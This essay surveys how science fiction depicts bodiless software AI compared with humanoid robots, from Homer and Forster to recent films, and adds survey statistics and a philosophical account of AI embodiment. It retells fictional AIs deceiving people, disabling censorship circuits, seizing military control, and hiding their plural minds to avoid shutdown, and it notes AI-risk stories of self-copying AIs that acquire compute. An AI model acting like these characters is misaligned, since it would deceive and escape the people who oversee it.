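# Disembodied software AI and humanoid robots in science fiction

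## Robots and thinking computers in science fiction: the background

Writers and film-makers have mostly pictured artificial intelligence (AI) in one of two ways. The humanoid robot, the more common of the two in mainstream science fiction, is a machine with a roughly human body that contains, or appears to contain, the mind that moves it. C-3PO in *Star Wars* and the killer in *The Terminator* are examples. The other is a mind with no human body, which may sit in a single huge computer, spread through a network, or exist as a program that can run on many machines. An AI of this last kind, which belongs to no particular body, is called a software AI. Today's commercial chatbots are software AIs, as are most of the AIs in stories by people who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe.

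### The artificial person

The oldest known story of something like AI is in Homer's *Iliad*, from about the eighth century BCE, according to *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 Royal Society report on four workshops about how people imagine and discuss the technology. Hephaestus, the lame smith of the gods, is waited on by golden attendants who look like living young women and have intelligence, a voice and strength. Greek legend also credited him with making Talos, a bronze giant who patrolled the shores of Crete and threw stones at pirates. These early stories already included the two jobs that robots most often do in films, domestic service and killing. The book of the *Iliad* that describes the golden attendants also has self-moving tripods, as the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Robots* entry notes, and these look nothing like people. Aristotle saw them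 as a model for a workforce that could replace slaves.

Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) supplied the plot that later writers kept using, in which a maker loses control of what he has made. The first characters to be called robots appeared in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), short for *Rossum's Universal Robots*. His brother Josef suggested the word, which comes from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. Like Shelley's creature, Čapek's robots are made of organic material rather than machinery, and are closer to what science fiction now calls androids. They rise up and destroy their masters. Literary Hub's *It's Been 100 Years and the Robots Still Haven't Taken Over* describes the play as the prototype for a succession of robot stories and films.

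Metal people already existed in fiction, and popular culture soon transferred Čapek's word "robot" to them. In *Computers in Fiction*, the cultural historian Franklin (2000) identifies their archetype as Tik-Tok, a copper man with a patent steel brain who first appeared in L. Frank Baum's *Ozma of Oz* (1907). Franklin also traces the metal woman built by a scientist in Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927) directly back to Olimpia, the clockwork beauty in E. T. A. Hoffmann's story "The Sandman" (1816).

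Isaac Asimov did more than anyone to settle what a robot was. His robots have "positronic brains" with three built-in laws, in order of priority: never harm a human, obey orders, and protect yourself. Asimov described the laws as his answer to a widespread "Frankenstein complex", a fear of machines turning on their makers. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction questions this explanation, since the magazines of around 1940 were full of gentle, self-sacrificing robots. The fear returned strongly after the atom bomb. The killer robot had its greatest success in the 1980s, in film more than in books, with *The Terminator* (1984). The title character is a machine that passes for a muscular man and takes its orders from Skynet, a computer network that never appears on screen.

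### The mind without a human body

Samuel Butler worried about machines evolving until they replaced people as early as 1872, in "The Book of the Machines", part of his novel *Erewhon*. Franklin's choice for the first masterpiece on that theme is *The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909), which describes a future in which people live alone in small hexagonal rooms underground. A worldwide system, the Machine, brings them food, baths, music and medicine at the press of a button and carries their voices and pictures to one another. Vashti, a lecturer, hardly ever leaves her room. Her son Kuno climbs to the surface through an old ventilation shaft, but the Machine's Mending Apparatus, a swarm of long white worm-like tubes, drags him back down. He tells his mother that the Machine now develops, "but not on our lines". Other people have begun to kiss its instruction manual and pray to it. When the Mending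 Apparatus breaks down, nobody understands the system well enough to repair it, and the underground civilisation dies.

Forster made the Machine frightening without giving it a face, whether or not it is an AI. The Royal Society calls it one, and Franklin writes that it makes all the decisions. Forster's own text is less clear, and can be read as describing something closer to a power grid than to a mind. The Machine never speaks or states a purpose. A human Central Committee publishes the manual and threatens Kuno with expulsion to the surface. The narrator blames the loss of control on comfort and on specialisation, which has left each worker knowing only one part of the Machine.

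E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" first appeared in the *Oxford and Cambridge Review* in November 1909, eleven years before Čapek's robots. The Royal Society's report dates the story to 1928, the year of Forster's collection *The Eternal Moment and Other Stories*.

Few writers immediately followed Forster on this point. According to Franklin, most writers who imagined a thinking machine before the 1940s made it look human. The idea of a mechanical brain first developed as an accessory to the mechanical man, according to the *Computers* entry in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction. In an 1879 story by Edward Page Mitchell, for instance, the computer goes inside a man's head. Engineers then built the first electronic computers, which filled rooms and did not look human.

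The best early story about a networked machine, *A Logic Named Joe* (Leinster, 1946), draws little on that hardware. Murray Leinster was the pen name of Will F. Jenkins, who, according to the Computer History Museum, probably had little first-hand knowledge of computing research. In the story, every home has a "logic", a screen with keys that people use for news, films, sums, phone calls and advice. Each logic connects to the "tank", a building that stores every known fact and recorded programme.

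One logic leaves the assembly line with a flaw too small for any gauge to detect, and the flaw makes it an individual. The narrator, a repairman, later names it Joe. Joe wants to do its job well and has no grudge against anyone. From a family's living room, it accesses the tank, disables the censorship circuits and puts a notice on other people's screens inviting them to ask how to do whatever they want. People ask, and a fourteen-year-old learns to counterfeit money, while a researcher solves an electronics problem that had occupied his colleagues for thirty years. There are fifty-four more robberies than usual in the next twenty-four hours. When the repairman begs a technician to shut down the tank, the technician refuses because every business and every phone call now depends on it.

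Joe never moves. All the damage comes through the network and through people who act on the answers. When the family switch Joe off for the evening, the whole service stops until the children switch Joe back on the next day. The repairman ends the trouble by asking a public logic where the unusual unit is. Logics cannot lie, so he gets the address, swaps Joe for an ordinary logic and puts Joe in his cellar. Leinster had separated an AI's reach from its location, but he still gave it a location, so whoever found the box could stop it.

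The narrator also says Joe is nothing like "one of these ambitious robots you read about", which decide to wipe out the human race. By 1946 such robots were already enough of a cliché for a magazine writer to joke about them.

After the war, science fiction featured both humanoid robots and disembodied computers, and some authors wrote about both. Asimov followed his early robot stories with "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), in which four computers manage the world's economy. In Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1964), the world's telephone network comes alive. The title links this bodiless mind to Frankenstein, the most famous name in stories about artificial beings with humanlike bodies. In Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), Mike, the central computer of a lunar colony, helps to lead a revolution against Earth and takes on male and female personalities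 at will.

Films have featured both robots and thinking computers almost from the beginning. According to a summary of research on more than fifty AI films (The Conversation, 2024), Robby the Robot appeared in *Forbidden Planet* in 1956 and returned a year later in *The Invisible Boy* to defeat an evil supercomputer. HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, followed in 1968. In the 1980s, films such as *WarGames* (1983) began to show computers connected to networks, and from the 1990s some fictional AIs could move between the network and a body. The Puppet Master in the Japanese animation *Ghost in the Shell* (1995) lives in the internet and borrows artificial bodies when it wants them.

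In books, the turn to networks came with cyberpunk, a 1980s movement whose writers set their stories among hackers and inside computer systems. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on computers, William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984) began cyberpunk's fashion for sentient software. *The Terminator* came out the same year.

AI without a human body had appeared in science fiction for most of a century, but it was less prominent than the robot. The Royal Society counts the Terminator films among the most instantly recognisable portrayals of intelligent machines and describes stories of bodiless AI as a "notable sub-genre". Its note on a 2019 event for AI researchers, *How we talk about AI and why it matters*, records that the public typically thinks of AI as an embodied, superhuman intelligence.

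### What a present-day AI is

The AI systems now in use belong to the less prominent line, though they differ from Joe and Mike in ways that their authors did not foresee. *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity* (Stone, 2025) explains that a chatbot such as ChatGPT learns from huge amounts of human text to predict the most likely next word. During this training, a computer gradually adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called the model's weights, until the predictions are good. When training ends, the weights are stored in a file. For the largest models, the file holds hundreds of billions of numbers or more, but it still fits on a few ordinary hard drives, and anyone who can open it can copy it.

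A model's file of weights does nothing until someone loads it onto a computer with suitable chips and runs it. Each running copy is called an instance. A company with millions of customers runs many instances of the same model at once. They have the same abilities, but each handles its own conversations and tasks. Stopping one instance doesn't affect the file or the other instances. In Leinster's story, switching Joe off ended the trouble because only one device had the flaw.

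All of this takes compute, the processing power needed to train or run an AI. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips working for weeks or months. Running one instance takes far less, though the largest models still need more than a laptop can supply. Most of the chips are in data centres, large buildings full of computers with their own power supply and cooling. So a software AI is also physical. It needs chips and electricity, and somebody owns the building and pays the bills. It can move to another building if the weights and enough compute are there.

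A language model produces text. To make it an agent, which pursues a task over many steps, programmers connect it to software that turns some of the text into actions. The model writes a command, such as one to search the web or run code, and the software carries it out and returns the result as text. The model reads the result and writes the next command, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or someone stops it. The things an agent can operate this way are its tools. It often also has accounts, such as an email address, a login at a company that rents out computers, or a means of payment. Although it has no hands, an agent with these tools and accounts can do much of what an office worker does at a keyboard.

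Some experts would object to putting such systems in the same history as HAL. The linguist Emily Bender argues in Stone's article that today's tools share little more than a name with the thinking, feeling AIs of science fiction, and that people who sense a mind behind the words are imagining it. She may be right that there is no mind, but a file of weights is just as easy to copy whether or not anything in it thinks or feels. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the machine-learning methods behind these models, says an AI does not have to be self-aware to threaten human life.

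### The people who worry, and why they write stories

Bengio's worry has long been shared by the AI risk community, a loose group of researchers and writers who take seriously the possibility that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. Many of them met through LessWrong, a discussion site that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, or through effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Others work at AI companies or AI safety organisations. They disagree about how likely a disaster is and what to do about it. They also write a surprising amount of fiction, partly because their central fear concerns events that have not happened. An essayist can simply assert that an AI might gain control of the world's computers, but a storyteller has to work out how it happens, including which computers are involved,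 who paid for them, and why nobody shut them down. Other people can then criticise the weak steps. Stories also reach people who would never read a technical paper. Critics reply that the fear itself is fiction. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang, for one, finds the extinction argument wholly implausible and thinks its believers are projecting the ruthlessness of Silicon Valley start-ups onto machines.

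The AIs in this community's stories are nearly always programs in data centres. They copy themselves, acquire money and compute, and get things done through people. But much of the public expects an AI to have a face and hands. What does a reader miss when a story portrays the AI as a robot?

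## What "disembodied" means, tested on hard cases

People who classify fictional AIs disagree about which ones have bodies, so comparing the two kinds of AI requires a definition first. HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is a good example. *Gendered AI*, Sci-fi Interfaces' survey of AI characters in film and television, files HAL under "architectural", its label for AIs fixed to a building's walls, but elsewhere cites HAL as an example of a character with no body. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) groups HAL with a semi-automatic car and a combat aircraft. On its scale from 0 to 1, that group averages 0.93 for physical presence, almost as high as the humanlike robots at 0.97.

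Both descriptions make sense. HAL has no arms or legs, but it belongs to one ship and cannot leave. The word "body" covers several things that always go together in a person and can come apart in a machine. Four questions separate them:

1. Is the AI in one place?
2. Is there only one of it?
3. Does destroying the body destroy the mind?
4. Can it act only with that body?

The answer to all four questions is yes for a classic humanoid robot and no for a pure software AI. Such an AI can run in several buildings and in many copies at once, survives the loss of any one computer, and acts through whatever devices and accounts it can reach.

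The criteria do not include shape, so a metal spider with its only brain in its abdomen would be as embodied as C-3PO. This fits how philosophers use the word. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (Shanahan, 2025) calls chatbots disembodied because they do not interact continuously with a lasting physical world through one confined body that both perceives and acts.

### Six difficult AIs

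| AI | In one place? | Only one? | Does the mind die with the body? | Acts only with that body? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data, *Star Trek: The Next Generation* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| HAL 9000, *2001* | Yes, a ship | Yes, but it has a twin on Earth | Yes | Yes |
| A T-800, *The Terminator* | Yes | No, it is a production model | Yes | Yes |
| Skynet, *Terminator 3* | No | Yes | No | No |
| Lacia, *Beatless* | No | Yes | No, if the body is only an interface | No |
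| Socrates, opening of *Crystal Society* | Yes | No, it holds several minds | Yes | Mostly |

Data, the android officer on the starship *Enterprise*, is the simplest case. He has one brain in one head, and he works the ship's controls with his fingers like everyone else. His brother Lore has the same design but is clearly a different person. In the episode "The Measure of a Man" (1989), a scientist wants to take Data apart to learn how to build more androids like him, and offers to store his memories in a computer in the meantime. This puts a lot at stake because no other copy of Data is running elsewhere. Data refuses because he doubts that everything in his memories would survive the transfer, and a hearing rules that the choice is his.

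Later writers were less strict. In the film *Star Trek: Nemesis* (2002), Data copies his memories into another android before he dies in an explosion, and in the series *Star Trek: Picard* (2020) his mind turns up in a computer simulation. By then, the answer to the third question was no longer a clear yes, even for Data.

HAL looks nothing like Data but gets nearly the same answers, because it is really a robot whose body is a spaceship. It watches the crew through cameras all over the ship, controls the doors and life support, and kills an astronaut with a small space pod that has mechanical arms. But everything it does happens in or near that one ship. When the surviving astronaut, Dave Bowman, enters HAL's memory room and pulls out the modules one by one, HAL's voice slows down and its mind fails, and no copy elsewhere takes over.

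However, a second computer of the same model is on Earth, and the two disagree about whether part of the ship's antenna system is about to fail. The film-makers treat the twin as a separate individual, an assumption that chatbots have since made less obvious.

The Terminator films contain both a robot and a software AI. The T-800 that arrives in 1984 is cut off from Skynet and carries its own mind, so the chase ends when a factory press crushes it. Skynet, however, has lost only one mass-produced machine. In *Terminator 3* (2003), Skynet uses a virus to trick the American military into granting it autonomy, as the SF Encyclopedia's entry on the film explains. John Connor and Kate Brewster travel to a mountain base to destroy what they believe is Skynet's core, but they find an old fallout shelter. Skynet is software spread across the world's ordinary computers, so it has no core to destroy.

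Skynet still counts as one mind, even though it is spread across many computers. Each computer in a spread-out mind does part of the thinking, so cutting the connections would damage it, whereas a copy is complete and can carry on alone. Large AI models today are both spread out and copied, since a single instance often needs several chips working together and the company that owns the model runs many instances.

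Satoshi Hase's novel *Beatless* takes place in 2105, when humanlike machines called hIEs ("humanoid interface elements") work as servants. Lacia is an hIE that looks like a young woman, and most people would call it a robot at first sight. It rescues a schoolboy named Arato from an attack on the condition that he become its owner and take responsibility for whatever it does.

Osawa and colleagues nevertheless grouped Lacia with Skynet. With help from six critics and a writer from Japan's association of science fiction writers, they collected 115 fictional AIs, scored them on traits such as human shape, language and connection to a network, and used a statistical method to sort them into clusters. They named Lacia and Skynet's cluster "infrastructure". Its members average 0.98 for network connection, compared with 0.07 for the humanlike cluster. For human shape, the infrastructure AIs average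 0.43 with a very wide spread, so some look like people and others have no visible form.

Osawa and colleagues describe Lacia as a "humanoid interface" in a world where AI runs as infrastructure, monitoring and predicting what people do. Hase, who wrote *Beatless*, co-wrote the paper, so it is a good source on what Lacia is meant to be, but its claim that *Beatless* is a key story for the design of future AI is less reliable.

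*Crystal Society* (2016), a novel by an AI researcher from the LessWrong community, breaks the link between mind and body in the other direction, by putting several minds into one robot. Its Spanish edition, *Sociedad* (Harms, 2021), opens with a mind called Face waking inside a laboratory robot that the scientists call Socrates. Face wants to know human beings and be adored by all of them. One of its siblings, Dream, wants only to be clever, and another, Vista, wants to perceive everything. The minds share a memory and a body. To steer the body, a mind spends "strength", a kind of currency that goes to the siblings it overrules, and it earns strength by helping the others. This bargaining determines what Socrates says aloud.

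The scientists believe they have built one mind. The night before, they deleted Vista and installed a slightly different version, which doesn't know it had a predecessor. One of them, Dr Naresh, assures Socrates that nobody died, since a module is only a subprogram and Socrates is the sum of its parts. Socrates replies that "I" and "we" are different. Another scientist, Dr Gallo, decides to unplug the whole system. According to the robot's memory, everyone inside died the last time that happened, so the minds agree to call themselves "I" from now on and pass for a single healthy mind.

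So the third question has to cover whether a body can outlast a mind, as well as the reverse. The minds in Socrates cannot outlive the power supply, but any one of them can disappear while the body looks the same as before.

If the six are sorted by their answers rather than their looks, HAL belongs next to Data, and Lacia next to Skynet.

### Container, tool and face

An AI's body can be a container for its mind, a tool or a face. The easiest way to tell which is to ask what the AI would lose if someone destroyed the body. Destroying a container destroys the mind. Destroying a tool removes a way of doing something until the AI finds another tool, and destroying a face removes a way of dealing with people.

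Data's head is a container for his mind, as the ship is for HAL's. The pod that HAL uses to kill is a tool, which HAL could lose without any effect on its mind. The heroes of *Terminator 3* know that the robots chasing them are Skynet's tools, but they still expect to find a container that holds Skynet itself.

One body can do more than one of these jobs. A T-800 contains its own mind, is a weapon that Skynet sends out, and has living skin that serves as a face. In the first film, a soldier from the future explains that an earlier series had rubber skin and was easy to spot, so Skynet switched to flesh so its machines could get close to people.

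Lacia's body is useful in a fight, but people's responses to it matter most in the story. Hase calls this an "analog hack". A machine shaped like a person triggers the reactions that people have to one another, and whoever controls the machine can exploit those reactions. Osawa and colleagues write of hacking the human mind through social cues, including gender. Knowing about the hack gives little protection, as Arato keeps treating Lacia as a person even after it tells him plainly that it has no soul.

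Socrates has a face in this sense too. Its mouth moves along with the words, but its voice comes from loudspeakers. Harms has Face explain that the mouth is a fiction meant to make people more comfortable.

A face doesn't have to be solid, either. In *Blade Runner 2049* (2017), Joi is a mass-produced AI companion that appears as a hologram of a woman. Sci-fi Interfaces calls this type "virtual" because the body exists only as an image. Joi is software and should be hard to kill, but it asks its owner to delete it from his home system and keep it only on a portable device, so that it can die like a real girl. An enemy then stamps on the device. The hologram was only a face, but the device became Joi's container once it held the only copy.

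### Software still needs matter

Software is still physical, as Shanahan points out, but chatbots don't depend on any particular piece of equipment. Similarly, a novel survives as long as any copy of it does.

The software AI's "no" to the third question therefore has limits. Erasing every copy of the weights would destroy the AI. Cutting the power to every computer able to run it would only stop it, and it could start again when the power came back. Both would be very hard if the program were widely copied, but they are possible in principle.

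In *Terminator 3*, Skynet has no central core and runs on ordinary computers around the world. It begins its war by launching nuclear missiles at the cities where many of those computers are, and the same bombs would wreck power stations and cables. The film never explains what Skynet runs on afterward, and treats software without a core as if it needed no hardware at all.

Software also doesn't have to keep pace with events around it. Shanahan describes how a language model produces its answer in small pieces of text called tokens, each with a separate computation. An operator could pause the model after any token, use the chips for something else for any length of time, and then resume it without changing the answer. A child about to catch a ball can't pause like that, and neither can a robot walking down a staircase, which would fall if its mind stopped.

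To resume after such a pause, the model needs only its weights and the text so far, and it can resume on a different computer. An AI agent does face deadlines when it bids in an auction or talks to someone who might hang up, but those deadlines come from the task, not from a body.

### What "it" refers to

If an AI has no single body, it is unclear what "shut it down" means. Shanahan, a researcher at Imperial College London who also works for Google, approaches the problem by asking what the word "I" refers to. We can reasonably look to a person's living body to identify who they mean by "I", but he finds several candidates when a chatbot uses the word.

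When a software AI says "I", the word might mean the model itself, including its design and weights. It might mean the running process that generated the word, which could be spread over more than one data centre. That process usually serves many users at once, so "I" might cover all the current instances or only the one talking to this user. Or it might mean the model plus the saved state of one conversation, which the user can reopen long after it seemed finished.

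In ordinary use, "I" shifts between these meanings. Suppose a chatbot says, "I am still learning, and this conversation will help me improve." Here "I" has to mean something larger than the present exchange, because the conversation could at most become training material for a later version. If the chatbot then says, "I was speaking figuratively when I called myself happy," "I" means the speaker in this conversation. If the user objects that it claimed real happiness in another window, the chatbot can fairly deny having said so.

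In the film *Her* (2013), the hero is heartbroken to learn that Samantha, the AI he loves, is holding 8,316 other conversations and is in love with 641 other people. Samantha is one mind in thousands of places and, as Shanahan observes, knows about all of them, whereas each instance of the chatbots he describes has no access to what the others are doing. Those instances are more like HAL and its twin on Earth, which share a design but can still disagree.

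Shanahan doesn't think anyone has to choose one candidate, and he doubts that there is a hidden fact about what "I" really means. His objection is that people assume a self cannot be copied, edited, merged with another self or restored to last week's version, but all of these are easy to do to a conversation, which is a piece of text plus a program. A user can go back to an earlier point in a chat and take it in a new direction, leaving two continuations with an equal claim to be the original speaker.

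He finds that no candidate for the AI's self withstands close examination, leaving only how people agree to talk about it. He compares this to the Buddhist idea of emptiness, that nothing exists independently of everything else, and suspects that the human self would not withstand the same examination much better.

This is a good reason to be suspicious of any story in which a program fears death exactly as a person would. Harms avoids this mistake by giving Face no inborn urge to survive. Face objects to dying only because the dead cannot be known or adored.

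The objection matters less for practical questions. An engineer who has to stop an AI can specify whether that means one instance, every instance, or every copy of the weights, without needing a theory of the self. The four questions then have definite answers. An instance may be in one place and end when its computer fails, while the weights can be stored in many places at once.

Shanahan also limits his argument to chatbots of early 2024 and leaves out tools and memory that lasts between conversations. Many AI agents now have both. Lasting memory gives an agent something closer to a life story, but that memory is also a file, and anyone with access to it can copy it.

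## How often fictional AI has a human body, and why

Two surveys give a rough idea of how common the humanoid robot is. Osawa and colleagues looked mostly at novels and found that about 40% of the AIs were humanlike. Christopher Noessel, the designer who writes Sci-fi Interfaces, looked at films and television and found that about 74% were robots. The real gap between page and screen is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because "humanlike" and "robot" are different categories and the two surveys chose their examples in nearly opposite ways.

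### The count in print

Of the 115 AIs that Osawa and colleagues studied, 93 first appeared in novels, 12 in comics, seven in films and three in plays. They date from 1912 to 2019. Two experts scored the AIs' traits and agreed closely, at 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The AIs fell into four types based on their scores. Besides the humanlike and infrastructure AIs, there are "buddies", which are conscious helpers built into things like cars and aircraft, and "machines", which do one job and understand little else.

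| Type | Example | 1912–1945 | 1946–1995 | 1996–2019 | Total | Average score for network connection (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlike | Astro Boy | 7 | 32 | 7 | 46 | 0.07 |
| Buddy | HAL 9000 | 2 | 19 | 5 | 26 | 0.02 |
| Infrastructure | Skynet | 0 | 14 | 11 | 25 | 0.98 |
| Machine | The Robot Mother in "The Mechanical Mice" | 3 | 9 | 6 | 18 | 0.11 |

The humanlike robot is the largest type, but most of the AIs are something else.

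All the infrastructure AIs in the sample date from 1970 or later, beginning with Shin'ichi Hoshi's *Voice Net*, about an AI that runs on a telephone network. Osawa and colleagues suggest that writers needed real computers and telecommunications before they could imagine such AIs. This can't fully explain the date, because Leinster wrote about a mischievous machine on a network in 1946, and in 1964 Clarke wrote about a telephone system that becomes conscious. The experts either passed over those stories or scored them in a way that put them in another group. The 1970 starting date therefore applies only to this sample, though the type clearly became more popular later.

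In the most recent period, infrastructure AIs outnumber humanlike ones by 11 to 7. This would be an important change if it held up, but the numbers are small and the paper is inconsistent about them. Its table lists 29 works from 1996 onwards, while its text gives the total as 37. If all eight extra works had humanlike AIs, the humanlike type would be ahead again.

The bigger problem is that the experts chose for variety as well as influence. When several AIs were alike, they kept the original, and when one story had several AIs, they kept the most unusual. Many imitations of Asimov's robots could therefore count for no more than one unusual AI, such as the one controlled by slime mould in a 2019 Japanese story. The 40% is closer to a share of distinct ideas than a share of books, and the share of all science fiction novels with humanlike robots is probably higher.

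The sample is also almost entirely Japanese and American, with 55 works from Japan and 52 from the United States. Osawa and colleagues acknowledge this bias and warn that other countries might show different trends.

### The count on screen

Noessel's *Untold AI* (2018) grew out of a workshop in Norway, where he and eight participants listed every AI they could think of from film and television. He later added titles from Wikipedia and the film database IMDb, for a total of about 120. He counted stories rather than characters because he wanted to know what lesson about AI an audience would take from each one.

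The 74% comes from a later post in *Untold AI* and conflicts with an earlier post, in which Noessel put robots at roughly 84% of stories, "virtual" AIs at 42% and both at 16%. These figures can't all be right, because they total 110% when stories with both are counted once (84 + 42 − 16). Replacing 84 with 74 brings the total to exactly 100%, so the 84 is probably a typing error. If so, 58% of the stories have only robots, 26% have only virtual AIs, and 16% have both.

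About two in five of these films and shows include an AI that isn't a robot. Some of those AIs aren't software, since Noessel's "virtual" group also includes giant computers with controls on the wall.

His robots aren't all humanoid, because he used the word for any AI in a self-contained body that moves around, including WALL·E and the mechanical dogs in the *Black Mirror* episode "Metalhead". A fairer comparison with print would combine the humanlike, buddy and machine types, which each average above 0.9 for physical presence and together make up 78% of Osawa's sample. That total includes ship's computers such as HAL, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that novelists give AIs bodies about as often as film-makers do. Any real difference is more likely to be in how human the bodies look.

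Noessel's second survey, for *Gendered AI*, is better suited to that question. It covers 327 characters, from *Metropolis* (1927) to *Upgrade* (2018), and Sci-fi Interfaces sorts them into nine kinds of embodiment. Four are robots: those that pass for human, obvious machines with human proportions, more mechanical ones like WALL·E, and robot animals. The others are vehicles, buildings, a personal computer (one character), images such as holograms, and AIs with no particular body. So many characters pass for human that Noessel set out to explain why.

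AIs with no particular body are much rarer. Sci-fi Interfaces lists only nine that have a male or female voice, fewer than 3% of all the characters. They include Samantha in *Her* and JARVIS, Iron Man's assistant. The list leaves out AIs without such a voice, and it isn't always clear which AIs belong on it. It includes the computer that runs the spaceship in *WALL·E*, but HAL, which also runs a spaceship, is listed under buildings.

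Noessel sorted the characters himself and warned readers that he is not a data scientist. When one reader objected that nine categories left too few characters in each, he replied that his results had passed a statistical test for random noise. That test can't correct for the choice of titles, which leans heavily towards Hollywood. American companies helped make 103 of the 120 productions in *Untold AI*, while India, which makes far more films than the United States, contributed four.

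*Untold AI* also counts every sequel separately. Star Wars, Transformers, Terminator and RoboCop supply twenty of its titles, about a sixth of the list, and all four series are full of robots. Osawa's experts tried to leave out repeats, and this difference in method exaggerates the gap between print and screen. Counting sequels still makes sense for measuring what audiences see, since millions of people watched each of those films.

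AI on screen is usually a robot. In print, the humanlike robot is the most common single type, but other types make up a larger share than they do on screen.

### Why so many AIs look like people

One of the Royal Society's explanations is that people treat themselves as the model of intelligence. At least in the West, humans are widely thought to be the cleverest animals, so people who imagine another clever being, whether a god, a demon or a machine, tend to give it a human form. This applies to novelists as much as to film-makers, so it can't explain a difference between them. It also doesn't fit Osawa's versatility scores very well. Experts rated how many different kinds of task each AI could handle, and infrastructure AIs averaged 0.79, compared with 0.41 for humanlike ones.

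According to the Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), Japanese fiction also gives most of its AIs bodies, though they are more often friends or tools than servants. The report contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, a pudgy robot cat. Doraemon has a body and a personality but doesn't look human, so writers don't have to make an AI human to make it lovable.

A second explanation is that fictional machines often do human jobs. C-3PO works as a translator and diplomat, so he looks like a metal person. The print survey supports this explanation. Housework is the most common job for the humanlike AIs (11 of 46), followed by outdoor physical labour. Of the 25 infrastructure AIs, 15 manage facilities, which doesn't require hands.

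If a fictional AI's form depends on its job, fewer AIs should have human bodies as writers start to imagine them running systems instead of doing housework. That would help explain why the infrastructure type came later, but it gives no reason to expect a gap between novels and films, since both can show robots doing housework.

Noessel and the Royal Society both point out that stories are mostly about people. Noessel argues that science fiction is usually more about how people live together than about technology, and that a robot that passes for human lets a writer change one or two rules of human life and see the effect. Hermann (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, similarly argues that science fiction is drama for a human audience, and that writers often make AI humanlike so that the drama works.

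Novelists want drama as much as filmmakers do, but they can create it by telling readers what a mind is thinking, as Harms does with Face. A film usually has to show something, so the need for drama leads to human bodies more often on screen than in novels.

The most obvious advantage of a human body on screen is its face. Viewers read emotions in a human face far more easily than in a machine, and Noessel suspects that actors prefer to work without a layer of rubber or a puppet in the way. In *2001*, HAL's unblinking camera eye is frightening because it shows no emotion. That suits a cold villain, but it would be hard to build a love story around such a character. The Royal Society notes that the robots in the television series *Westworld* are easy to identify with because human actors play them and show human emotions.

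Cost matters too. A film can turn an actor into a robot with one line of dialogue, while a visible machine requires a costume like Robby's in *Forbidden Planet*, a puppet, hours of make-up or computer effects. This explains why so many screen robots look exactly like people instead of like metal. Faces are a better explanation than cost for why the AI is a robot at all, since a voice from a loudspeaker is cheaper still.

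The way films are financed also tends to keep familiar kinds of AI on screen. The director Lana Wachowski, whom the Royal Society quotes, complains that studios approve new films based on old ones. A novel costs little to produce, so a publisher can take a chance on a strange idea more easily than a studio can. AI in print should therefore differ from AI on screen, but this doesn't explain why robots became popular in the first place. If a film with a different kind of AI became a big hit, studios could quickly copy that instead.

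In Noessel's survey, AIs that pass for human are female significantly more often than male, while robots with human proportions that are obviously machines are more likely to be male. Wanting cheap effects and readable faces doesn't explain this difference, since those motives should apply equally to male and female AIs. The Royal Society's complaint about "hyper-sexualised" machines, such as Ava in *Ex Machina* (2014), suggests that film-makers also give some AIs human bodies so that other characters and the audience will desire them.

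### Recent films and series

Both surveys end before ChatGPT came out in 2022 and gave millions of people their first long conversation with a software AI, but films had already begun to change what was frightening about AI. *Threat, liberation and relationship* (Kurpicz-Briki, 2024) summarises Nadine Hammele's study of Western AI films from the 1970s to the 2010s. In the 29 films where an AI threatens individuals or society, the danger up to the 1990s came mainly from toughness and physical strength. By the 2010s it came more from cunning, manipulation and network connections. A manipulative AI can still have a body, as Ava does, but it can be dangerous without one.

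The Entity, the villain of *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) and *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), has no body. It is a program that has spread through the world's networks and can falsify what people see and hear through them. At the start of the first film, it shows a Russian submarine crew an enemy that isn't there, and the torpedo they fire turns around and sinks them. Later it imitates a colleague's voice over the radio to send the hero, Ethan Hunt, the wrong way. American intelligence officers come to distrust their computers so much that they have their files typed out on paper. In the second film, the Entity takes over one country's nuclear weapons after another.

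The Entity has no body, but Hunt still has physical things to chase and fight. The Entity's original source code is in the wrecked submarine, and he needs a key in two halves to reach it. In the first film, a human killer named Gabriel fights for the Entity. At the end of the second, Hunt's team lures the Entity into a small storage device, and a pickpocket pulls the device out before the Entity can escape.

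Other recent productions give a software AI a human face in different ways. In the series *Mrs. Davis* (2023), the heroine is a nun who refuses to use an AI that much of the world uses. It talks to her through people who wear earpieces and repeat its words. The AI judge in *Mercy* (2026) appears to the accused on a screen, with the face and voice of the actor Rebecca Ferguson. Both examples fit the idea that films need readable faces more than robots.

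Humanoid robots still appear in recent films. The title character of *M3GAN* (2023) is a child-sized doll that becomes murderously protective of the girl it looks after. *The Creator* (2023) is about a war over AI in which the supposed superweapon looks like a small child. In *Companion* (2025), a young woman discovers that she is a robot and that her boyfriend controls her settings from his phone.

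Some films now start with software and then give it a body. In *Tron: Ares* (2025), a company uses lasers to build bodies for its programs, but the bodies fall apart after 29 minutes, and the plot follows the search for code that would make them last. In the sequel *M3GAN 2.0* (2025), M3GAN has survived the destruction of its body and has been living in the family's computerised house, but it asks for a new body even though it could have stayed there.

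## Stories in which the AI is software

Writers in the AI risk community rarely give their software a body like M3GAN's. Four of their stories, published between 2014 and 2025, show how they tell a story without one and what they lose by doing so.

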